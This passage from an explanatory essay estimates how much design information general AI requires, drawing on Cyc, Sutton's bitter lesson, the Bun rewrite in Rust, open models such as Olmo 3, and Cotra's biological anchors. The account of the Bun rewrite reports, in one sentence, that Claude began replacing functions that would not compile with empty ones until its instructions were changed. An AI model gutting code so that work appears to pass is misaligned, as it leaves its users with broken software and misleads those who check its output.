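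Lenat never accepted that the approach was wrong. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), he and Gary Marcus acknowledged that ordinary language is difficult to turn into Cyc's logic, and proposed that language models could suggest new statements for Cyc to check. Marcus did not expect anyone to use Cyc instead of language models, but he argued in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that researchers still had to find a way for machines to represent and reason about common sense.

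Cyc is good evidence that a very large amount of hand-written knowledge, combined with logic, isn't enough to get a machine to start learning. It is weaker evidence about whether people could write a child machine. Most of what Lenat's staff entered was the kind of information a child learns by dropping things and watching people eat. They weren't trying to write the child's learning algorithm, which might be much shorter than Cyc.

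### Content or architecture

The economist Robin Hanson drew a more favourable lesson from Cyc. He and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they both wrote for, and one of their main disagreements was about what makes a mind powerful.

Hanson thought general intelligence was mostly content, meaning a large stock of good knowledge and specialised tools. In his post *I Heart CYC*, he agreed with Lenat that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated architecture, the general organisation of a mind. If this is right, no single short insight will produce a general AI. Progress should be gradual, because people have to accumulate the content piece by piece, and many organisations should be able to share it.

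Yudkowsky put much more weight on architecture. Chimpanzee and human brains have nearly the same design, yet humans can learn vastly more. He inferred that a modest improvement in the design could matter more than any amount of knowledge added by hand.

His essay *Artificial Addition* (2007) had already attacked projects like Cyc through a parable. People who don't understand arithmetic try to build a calculator by entering sums one at a time, for example that seven plus six is thirteen. Their machine fails on any sum they haven't entered, so they conclude that it needs more facts. A table of sums for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need 10^20 entries, while a circuit that can add any of those pairs needs fewer than 200 elementary logic gates.

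The parable works because addition has a short rule. Yudkowsky's argument needed common sense to have one too, which Hanson doubted. Common sense might consist of a moderately short learning method and many facts that don't follow from any rule, such as which plants are poisonous. In that case they were partly talking about different things, since Yudkowsky was describing the design and Hanson was describing what it learns.

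Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human, without studying human games. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a fairly simple architecture could replace much accumulated expertise. Hanson replied that Go is a single, well-defined game, and that a general intelligence might still need a huge number of different tools.

Language models provide some support for both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. One general architecture can learn to translate, write programs and answer medical questions, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But it becomes good at these things only after training on an enormous amount of content, which fits Hanson's view. Very little of that content came from people entering facts for a machine to use, as Lenat's staff did.

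### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems. He wrote that this helps at first and is satisfying to do, but progress eventually stalls, and a breakthrough comes from general methods that can use more computing power, above all search and learning.

Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second. Many researchers had hoped to win with a program built on human understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that encoded what experts knew about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should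 stop trying to build them in and should build in only the methods that can find them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a few days later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing each neural network and preparing its training data. One of the most successful design ideas was convolution, which works because a cat in one corner of an image looks much like a cat in another. Brooks also objected that enormous computation is expensive, and that people learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do.

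Convolution saves a great deal. Suppose that a layer of a network turns an image of 200 × 200 dots into another image of the same size. If every dot in the first can affect every dot in the second, the layer needs

40,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 billion parameters

A convolution that looks at a 3 × 3 patch needs nine weights, which it applies at every position in the image. A person can describe this idea in a sentence, and without it the network would have to learn from data that every part of the image follows the same rules.

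Shimon Whiteson, who works on machine learning, made a related objection on Twitter. He agreed that researchers had thrown out much of the knowledge they once built in, but pointed out that what they kept, including convolution, had been essential. He sees the history of AI as a search for the right things to build in. Sutton could answer that everything they kept is an aid to learning, not a fact about cats or chess openings. That narrower claim seems largely right, and it is compatible with much of what Brooks and Whiteson said.

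Today's language models are less clear evidence for either side. They use a general learning method and huge amounts of computation, but they also start from a vast amount of human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said it was an open question whether they were an instance of his lesson, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

In the examples in Sutton's essay, as in the automated searches described earlier, a computer can score the results with little computation. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recogniser gets a word right or wrong. More computation is most useful when someone has already specified what counts as success.

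### Large programs and small organisms

People can write a program twice as large as the constrained genome, but they can't write a brain. The total number of bits is a bad measure of what people can design because it doesn't reflect how the parts depend on each other.

A program of a million lines contains about 5 × 10^11 pairs of lines. If any line could affect any other, nobody could keep track of all the interactions. Engineers therefore divide a program into modules that interact only in a few agreed ways. With 1,000 modules of 1,000 lines each, there are 5 × 10^8 pairs of lines within modules and 5 × 10^5 pairs of modules, about a thousandth as many pairs as before. A programmer who adds a driver for a new printer needs to understand the printer and the rules for drivers, but hardly any of the other drivers.

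Natural selection works without anyone understanding the design, so the parts don't have to be separate. One gene can help build several organs, and one process can do several jobs. Malmesbury thinks this is why organisms need so little DNA, and gives the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* as an example.

Suppose that an engineer had to make a microscopic robot that moves towards oxygen. The obvious design has sensors all over its surface, some way to compare their readings, and propellers on each side. Starving *B. subtilis* cells do something simpler:

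1. They gather into a tangled clump and keep growing lengthwise, but do not fully separate when they divide, so they form long chains.
2. Each cell twists as it grows. The chains can't rotate freely inside the tangle, so the strain pushes loops of them outwards like tentacles.
3. Cells that reach more oxygen grow faster, so more of the tentacles extend in that direction.
4. The cells at the ends finish dividing, and the colony starts again in the new place.

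No part of this mechanism has to measure oxygen or compare one side of the colony with the other. Malmesbury supposes that it could also lead the bacteria to food, though the experiments showed this only for oxygen. The mechanism takes few instructions because twisting, tangling and growth all contribute to the same result, which would also make it hard to invent.

Designs like this can also emerge in electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to configure part of a chip so that it could distinguish a low tone from a high one. Each configuration was 1,800 bits long and controlled 100 small cells. After several thousand generations of 50 configurations each, one worked almost perfectly. It used fewer than half of the cells and no clock, the regular signal engineers normally use to synchronize a circuit. Some of the cells it needed had no visible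 connection to the output, and the circuit became unreliable when the temperature changed too much. It apparently depended on physical details of that chip, which an engineer would have tried to make irrelevant.

People can produce very compact designs when they try, however. In 2004 a German group called .theprodukkt released .kkrieger, a first-person shooting game with detailed textures, lighting, monsters and music, in a file of 96 kilobytes. Stored in the usual way, its contents would reportedly have taken 200 to 300 megabytes. The file held instructions for making each texture, such as which patterns to combine and how to distort them, and the game carried them out when it started. (It also relied on Windows and its graphics software, much as DNA relies on a cell.)

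The group also used something like natural selection. Fabian Giesen, one of the programmers, later described a tool that recorded which parts of the code ran while someone played the game, then removed the rest. Nobody had pressed the "up" key in the menu during the recording, so the tool removed the code that handled it, and players of the released game could only move down in the menu.

After readers of his essay suggested other examples, Malmesbury agreed that he had underestimated people's ability to invent simple mechanisms. Training code is another example, since it is short and people write it by hand.

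But .kkrieger's makers already knew how to make a shooting game. They had to compress a solution, whereas the designers of a general AI would have to find one. Malmesbury's argument is most convincing when designers must do both at once, as with a mechanism whose parts are useless until several are right together. If the brain's learning algorithm is like that, engineers' experience of writing millions of lines of loosely connected code won't help them much.

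### Code written by AI

AI systems have made it much cheaper to produce large amounts of code. The best-documented recent case is the translation of Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude models to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He wanted Rust because it can detect many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

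Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the old code, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Claude also analysed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the busiest times about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel, and for each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked that code for faults.

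According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first complete draft took about two days, but none of it worked. When the models Sumner was using tried to compile it (convert it into a form a computer can run), they got about 16,000 error messages. At one point Claude started replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones, and Sumner had to change its instructions. The models then worked through the compiler's errors and the failing tests until every test passed on six kinds of machine.

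The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year for the same work. He has a stake in the result, but Bun's code is public, so other programmers can inspect it.

How much of the new program's information was new? What matters is the complexity of the Rust version given everything that already existed:

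K(Rust version | Zig version, tests, Claude)

Engineers probably specified little by hand when Claude translated Bun from one programming language to another. The old code specified what Bun should do in almost every situation, and the tests, which made more than a million individual checks on some machines, showed where the translation had gone wrong. Claude had learned both languages from code that other people had written.

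Sumner himself could have supplied at most roughly 0.8 megabytes, assuming Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second for 16 hours on each of the 11 days. He spent much of that time reading, so the true figure must be much lower. If the original code compressed at the same rate as Linux, it would take up about 2.6 megabytes.

The mistakes support this explanation. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the Zig version also updated some data, but Rust omits such checks from the finished program, so the update never happened. In another, a temporary value of 64 remained where the original used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests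 missed both faults.

COCOMO's organic formula gives about 147 person-years for writing a program of Bun's length from scratch, around 50 times Sumner's estimate for translating Bun by hand. That figure may well be too high, since Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, though that version was presumably much smaller. But part of the difference is the work of deciding what the program should do and discovering what goes wrong when people use it, which the translators didn't have to repeat.

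An engineer who asks Claude to write a general AI can't supply equivalent materials. The human brain is a working example, but nobody can read it as source code, and there is no quick test for general intelligence. AI models can still suggest algorithms, code them and run small experiments, which may speed up the search considerably. At 31 cents a line, Kurzweil's million lines would cost about $310,000, if someone could first specify precisely what the code should do.

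## Where the information in today's AI systems comes from

AI developers now write a training program, and most of the remaining information in the system comes from data. For a few models, anyone can check how much comes from each source, because the developers have published the code, data and weights.

### The code and the data

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small chatbot called nanochat in October 2025 as teaching material. Its code trains a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The code then trains the model to hold a conversation and runs the web page where people talk to it.

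According to Karpathy, the code for *nanochat* is 8,304 lines long, or 333,989 characters. Source code usually compresses by a factor of four to ten, so this would compress to 35 to 85 kilobytes. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that the model has about 561 million parameters and was trained on about 24 gigabytes of text. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 1.1 gigabytes.

This model costs about $100 to train and isn't very good. It gets 31% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would get 25%, and solves fewer than 8% of a set of school maths problems. But a better one needs hardly any more code. Karpathy lists three changes to the start-up script (more text, more layers and a smaller batch size) that produce a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

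A much stronger open model, Olmo 3, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe training its larger version, which has 32 billion parameters, or 64 gigabytes of weights. The first and longest stage, called pretraining, used 5.5 trillion tokens of text from a dataset that Ai2 (2025) has released in full. In an earlier dataset, Ai2 stored about 2.41 trillion tokens of web text in 4,197 gigabytes of compressed files, or 1.7 bytes per token. At that rate, Olmo 3's pretraining text would compress to nearly 10 terabytes.

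Olmo's code consists of separate programs for preparing data, pretraining, later training and testing. If these programs total 200,000 lines, which is only a guess, they would compress to about a megabyte at the same rate as Linux.

These figures leave out libraries, the ready-made code that a training program uses. The file listing nanochat's outside packages is 2,004 lines long. The most important package, PyTorch, takes up several gigabytes together with its supporting software for Nvidia's chips, far more than the constrained part of the human genome.

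However, most of that is compiled code for doing the same arithmetic quickly on different chips. In February 2026 Karpathy published microgpt, about 200 lines of Python that train and run a tiny language model without PyTorch or any other outside library. The same method would in principle work for a large model, but it would be too slow to be practical. The length of the libraries therefore mostly reflects the choice of reference machine and the need for speed, and little of their code determines what the model learns.

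Models with about a trillion parameters are less open. Moonshot AI released the weights of one, Kimi K2, in 2025 and reported training it on 15.5 trillion tokens, but did not release the data or the training code. Kimi K2 has about 31 times as many parameters as Olmo 3 and nearly three times as much training text. Its code needn't be much longer than Olmo 3's, since most of the increase in size comes from changing a few numbers.

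### How much the weights hold

The file size of a model's weights is a poor measure of what the model has learned. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (roughly, how large the number is) and seven for the remaining digits. Most weights in a model are similar in magnitude, so most of the 256 possible exponents never occur. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found only about 40 in use. *ZipServ* (2026) calculated that the exponents in three widely used models carry 2.6 to 2.7 bits of information each, so a weight needs about 10.6 bits instead of 16. At that rate, Olmo's 64 gigabytes would compress to 42.

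Most of those 10.6 bits do not come from learning. *LCT* (2026) calculates that random numbers drawn from a bell curve and stored in the same format carry about 10.5 bits each. An untrained network would therefore compress about as badly as a trained one, even though a seed a few bytes long can generate all of its random starting weights.

A better approach is to measure how much information a network can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented facts. For example, if each person's birthplace is one of 200 equally likely cities, a network that has stored a person's birthplace holds log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits about that person. After training on each fact 1,000 times, networks of many designs held about 2 bits per parameter. Rounding the weights to eight bits did not lower this figure, but rounding them to four bits lowered it to 0.7.

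In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn and can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 equally likely options, so a sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained network could predict a sequence well enough to encode it in 200 bits, it must have memorised the other 504.

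Researchers gave neural networks more and more sequences until the total each network had memorised stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. These figures are lower bounds on what the networks can memorise, because training may not find the best possible weights.

The result also depends on what the network has to remember. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method to random labels and got only 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes the range for facts to be 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and uses it to estimate the size of commercial models from the obscure facts they know.

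At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, Olmo 3 could hold 8 to 14 gigabytes, about a thousandth of the size of its compressed training text, so it can't have stored most of that text. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and then started to learn patterns that also applied to new text.

### Counting what a model has learned

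Capacity is a limit, and it is weak evidence of how much of a model's content is general skill. Finzi and colleagues used another method, prequential coding, which measures how much a network has learned by how its error falls. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the method to work by Jorma Rissanen in 1978 and Philip Dawid in 1984.

Suppose that Alice wants to send Bob a long text, and that both have the same training code and the same random seed.

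1. They start with identical untrained networks.
2. Alice encodes the first batch of text using her network's predictions. A token that the network gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits.
3. Bob decodes the batch, and both of them train their networks on it, so the networks remain identical.
4. They repeat this with the next batch until Bob has the whole text.

Alice never sends any weights, but Bob ends up with the trained network as well as the text. Her message must therefore contain enough information to specify both. If Bob had owned the trained network from the start, she could have sent the text more cheaply, and the difference between the two costs is an estimate of the network's own description length:

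Σ (error on each batch when first seen − error of the final network on that batch)

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that this is roughly the area between the curve and its final level on a graph of the error during training. The area is small for a network that learns fast, however many parameters it has.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied the coding scheme to a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Bob already has the images, and Alice sends only the correct label for each. Without a network, each label takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, for a total of about 199,000 bits. With prequential coding, the labels took 4,100 bits, and the resulting network recognised new digits with 99.5% accuracy. So the labels only had to supply about 500 bytes, and the images and the design of the network supplied everything else.

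Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting one cost from the other doesn't prove that the result measures the information in the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) partly closes this gap by proving that the excess cost of learning along the way can serve as an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, relative to the parameters that the same training method tends to produce. A complete description also has to include the training method, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out, but for nanochat that adds less than 100 kilobytes.

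A rough figure for large models follows from the way error falls as training text increases. In experiments, the part of the error that more data can remove is about B/D^β after D tokens. Adding up the area gives

β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI fitted these constants to data from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments and got β ≈ 0.37 and B ≈ 3,000, with the error measured in bits. With D = 5.5 trillion tokens, the area is about 2 × 10¹¹ bits, or 26 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation from other models and other text, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

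| | nanochat | Olmo 3 32B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 561 million | 32 billion | About 1 trillion |
| Training code, compressed | 35–85 kB | Perhaps 1 MB | Unpublished |
| Training text, compressed | 24 GB | About 10 TB | About 27 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 1.1 GB | 64 GB | 2 TB |
| Capacity at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.14–0.25 GB | 8–14 GB | 250–450 GB |
| Learned, estimated from falling error | 0.5 GB | 26 GB | 50 GB |

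For nanochat and Olmo, the estimates in the last row are about two or three times the measured capacity. They are probably too high, because prequential coding gives a larger figure when a network learns slowly. Kimi K2's capacity may be somewhat lower than the table suggests, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model with 32 experts held 1.3 times less information than an ordinary model of the same size.

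Despite these uncertainties, the learned information in nanochat and Olmo is over a thousand times the size of the compressed code. Olmo could hold at least 60 times as much information as Landauer thought an adult remembers.

### What people still supply

Besides supplying Olmo's code, people decided what text to train it on, how to test it and what to reward. Those decisions can be written down briefly, but some required substantial resources to make.

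The architecture was the least original part of Olmo 3. The model is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. When a transformer processes a token, it calculates how relevant each earlier token is and combines information from them accordingly. Ettinger and colleagues kept nearly all the settings of their previous model, OLMo 2. Their main change was to restrict three out of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens, which saves computation on long texts.

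They put much more work into the data. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* contains about 10 billion candidate documents with 9.3 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 87% of the tokens, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together only 0.04%. Recording a separate yes-or-no decision for every document would take about 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. The team instead wrote programs to remove duplicates, sort pages by topic and quality, and repeat the best ones. These rules are far shorter than the list of choices they produce.

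After pretraining, the model trained on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to improve its mathematics, coding and question answering, and then on long documents. Its later training included many examples of step-by-step reasoning written by other AI models. The information in those examples came partly from the other models' training data, so a full account of Olmo's sources would have to include that data too.

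Choosing between training methods also required a test that could detect small improvements. Small models often do no better than chance on maths problems and multiple-choice questions, so their scores may not show that a method has improved. For experiments with small models, Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, which let them detect smaller improvements.

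A choice that takes only two bits to record can be expensive to get right. To set the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) for one of the later stages, the team tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at their assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The team says it ran several experiments like this because the theory of these stages is less developed.

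The last stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Where a program can check the answer, people need to supply only the problems and the checker. But rewards are a slow way to teach, as Turing expected. A million attempts that each pass or fail provide no more than 125 kilobytes of information. In contrast, each token of ordinary text still carried, on average, about four bits of information that nanochat could not predict at the end of pretraining.

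Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution has more than 20,000 words, which might compress to 50 kilobytes. It can be this short because the model has already learned English and been trained on a great deal of writing about honesty and harm. A specification for an untrained network would have to define these ideas, so it would be much longer, and perhaps no one could write it.

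### A few large ideas or many small ones

Researchers could have found such short training code through a few insights or through many small improvements. They measure progress in algorithms by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. In an earlier study, Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient by this measure between 2012 and 2023.

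In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from by removing well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measuring how much worse the models became. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations in the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten, which left a factor of over 200 unexplained.

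Gundlach and colleagues then found that the value of some improvements depends on scale. Before the transformer, the usual design was the LSTM, a network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. When they trained both designs with different amounts of computation, the transformer's advantage grew as the computation increased. For example, if an advantage were 1.5-fold in a small experiment and doubled with every tenfold increase in computation, it would be nearly 400-fold after eight such increases.

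When they extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a gain of almost 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. Another improvement that depended on scale was a better balance between parameters and training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended about 20 tokens per parameter in 2022, and nanochat follows this rule.

Both ideas are short. The central operation of a transformer fits on one line of mathematics, and the rule about balance is a single number. This is good evidence that a few short ideas can matter more than a large collection of tricks. However, the extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes tested, and the result depends on which older method is used for comparison. The smaller improvements also multiply to a gain of less than 100-fold, which is still worth a lot of money at today's prices.

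The result also suggests that small experiments may miss the next short idea if its advantage appears only in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computation. Then even a sudden improvement in algorithms, such as one AI researchers might produce, would not have its full effect until developers had more chips.

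### The case that the recipe is nearly complete

In December 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, an extended version of Olmo 3. It can be compared unusually directly with OLMo 2 because both models have 32 billion parameters and nearly the same architecture.

| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 49% | 96% |
| AIME 2025, a harder mathematics contest | 1% | 78% |
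| Writing short programs (HumanEvalPlus) | 44% | 92% |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 37% | 31% |

The newer model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it also uses more computation on each question. Still, its developers achieved most of the improvement in mathematics by changing the data and the later training, with hardly any new design in the network itself. The model's knowledge of obscure facts got slightly worse.

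By 2026, commercial models were much more capable than Olmo. When Claude translated more than half a million lines of Bun, for instance, it had to follow one plan across the whole project and fix thousands of its own errors. This suggests that a short learning program and a lot of text can produce more than superficial imitation.

The most optimistic reading of this evidence is that developers already have nearly all the design they need, and now mainly need better data, more rewards and more computation. The training code is hundreds of times smaller than the constrained genome, so developers could add a lot to it before it became large by biological standards.

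### The case that something essential is missing

Critics agree that language models are useful but think the models lack parts that training on more text won't supply. The best-known critic, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that a system trained to predict words doesn't learn enough about how the physical world works to plan actions in it. He wants networks that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every detail.

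LeCun supports this with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes per second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

through vision alone, which is comparable with the text used to train the largest language models. But very little of that input may end up as knowledge, as Zheng and Meister's argument about the kittens suggests, and people who are born blind still develop normal intelligence. Vision may be the best way to learn some physical skills without being necessary for general intelligence.

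A second complaint is that models need too much data. The larger training set in BabyLM, a research competition, has 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by age 13. Olmo's 5.5 trillion tokens are roughly 4 trillion words, or 40,000 times as many. This complaint is hard to reconcile with LeCun's calculation, since a child who learns from 115 terabytes of vision isn't learning from little data. People who make both complaints need to explain which part of a child's experience counts as data.

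The third concerns continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills while working. A model can use the text it is given during a conversation, up to about 65,000 tokens for Olmo 3, but its weights normally stay fixed after training. Dwarkesh Patel compared this in 2025 to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away and writing notes for the next one. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they were.

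Written notes help more in office work than in music. For example, Sumner's translation guide was good enough for the copies of Claude that worked on Bun. Developers can also update a model's weights with new data, although this can damage older skills. It is therefore still unclear whether continual learning needs a new idea or better use of existing ones. Even a new idea could be as short to describe as the transformer.

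### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

In an interview with Patel in October 2025, Karpathy instead compared pretraining to evolution. He noted that a zebra can run within minutes of its birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have prepared its brain in advance. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate text on the internet. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model a starting point for learning other things.

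If this is right, comparing Olmo's 4 trillion words with a child's 100 million is unfair, because pretraining has to provide what a child gets from both evolution and childhood. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* gives this view some theoretical support. Training a network to predict each token from the previous ones rewards it for learning quickly within a single text. Pretraining can therefore act as a search for a learning method, which the model then applies to whatever a user gives it. In that respect, pretraining resembles evolution, which produced brains that learn during one lifetime.

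But the comparison weakens the case that language models confirm the small-design argument. How much counts as design depends on when we say learning starts. If it starts with pretraining, Olmo's design is about a megabyte of code, plus some libraries and human choices. If pretraining is treated as the equivalent of evolution, the design also includes the resulting weights, which may hold gigabytes of information. The brain's share of the genome is probably less than a hundredth of that.

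Karpathy suspects that much of the excess is unnecessary. He distinguishes the knowledge a model picks up in pretraining from the methods of thinking it also learns there, and proposes removing most of the knowledge to leave a "cognitive core" that looks up facts when it needs them. He guesses that a billion parameters might be enough. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, such a core would hold 250 to 450 megabytes, still several times as much as the constrained genome.

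Nobody has yet cleanly separated reasoning from stored knowledge, and it may not be possible, since people also reason partly by recalling similar cases. If a model with a small reasoning core could learn a new profession from a few textbooks and some practice, that would be much stronger evidence for a small design than the short training code is.

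## From an estimate of information to a forecast date

To turn an estimate of a design's size in bytes into a date, a forecaster also needs a rate, such as how fast people write programs or how fast the supply of computation grows, and has to assume that this rate is what limits progress in AI. The choice of rate has usually affected the date more than the number of bytes has.

### Lines of code and the complexity brake

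Kurzweil has long forecast that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. He relied mainly on trends in the price of computation and the resolution of brain scans. He used the genome to argue that software wouldn't be an obstacle once computers were fast enough and neuroscientists had seen how the brain works. He can't have reached 2029 by dividing the length of the program by the speed of programmers, because that gives a much earlier date. A million lines take at most about 1,200 person-years by Boehm's cost model, so 1,000 programmers who started in 2010 would have finished the following year.

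In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast that a period of extremely rapid change, which he calls the Singularity, will come around 2045. They argued that the Singularity would require software as capable as a mind, and that nobody could write such software without a scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected that understanding to come slowly because, as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to make further progress, an effect they called the complexity brake.

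Rising difficulty can cancel out exponential improvement in research tools. Suppose that each step towards understanding the brain takes twice as much work as the one before, and that better tools double researchers' productivity every two years. If the first step takes two years, so does every later one. Kurzweil's forecast date could therefore be wrong even if he is right about how quickly the tools improve.

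Allen and Greaves also argued that evolution and experience have refined every circuit in the brain individually, whereas a memory chip contains billions of identical parts. Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that this was impossible, because a separate design for every circuit would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, more than the genome can hold. He also denied that software improves slowly. One planning problem would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

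Kurzweil was right that the genome can't describe every circuit separately. But Allen and Greaves were mostly concerned with how hard the brain is to understand, and even a short description can be very hard to understand. Kurzweil's example of fast progress in software also came from a precisely defined problem that people already knew how to solve.

Neither side foresaw that developers would build capable language models without a theory of human cognition or a copy of the brain's design. Ai2, which Allen founded in 2014, trained some of these models, including Olmo 3.

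### Cotra's genome anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used computation instead of programming time to forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative model, meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

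Nobody knew how many FLOP would be enough, so Cotra made six estimates, each tied to something in biology, and gave each a probability. All of them assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of one brain growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short episodes | A brain-sized network learns from episodes of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
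| Genome | A model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium episodes | A brain-sized network learns from episodes of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long episodes | A brain-sized network learns from episodes of months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first | 10^41 | 10% |

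The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Only the genome anchor turns design information into a date. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, not among all possible arrangements of synapses, and Cotra considered whether developers could do the same. She gave the model 750 million parameters, one for each byte in her estimate of the genome's size. But she allowed it ten times as much computing as a brain, because human designs are probably less efficient than evolved ones.

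She also assumed that training would require very long episodes. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over whole generations. Developers might therefore have to observe each of two slightly different models through years of experience to tell which is the better learner. According to Epoch AI's summary of the method, a single data point in this anchor can last several years.

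The total is a product of three numbers:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per episode) × (number of episodes)

Cotra put the first at about 10^16. She let the episodes range from one year to 32, with a midpoint of about five and a half years, or 1.7 × 10^8 seconds. With one episode for each parameter, the result is

10^16 × (1.7 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^33

Her median of 3 × 10^33 corresponds to two or three episodes per parameter. A formula that she applies to a different example would require 28 per parameter and raise the total to about 4 × 10^34. This increase is small compared with the range she allowed for the number of parameters, which could be a thousand times higher or lower. The seconds are seconds of the model's experience, which a fast computer could get through much more quickly. Even one episode per parameter adds up to about four billion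 years of experience.

The size of the genome affects this calculation only through the number of episodes, so the key assumption is that each byte of design takes a few long trials to get right. Treating a byte as one parameter is a smaller problem. Parameters have a measured capacity of 2 to 3.6 bits each, so 750 million of them could hold 190 to 340 megabytes, which is less than the whole genome but more than its constrained part.

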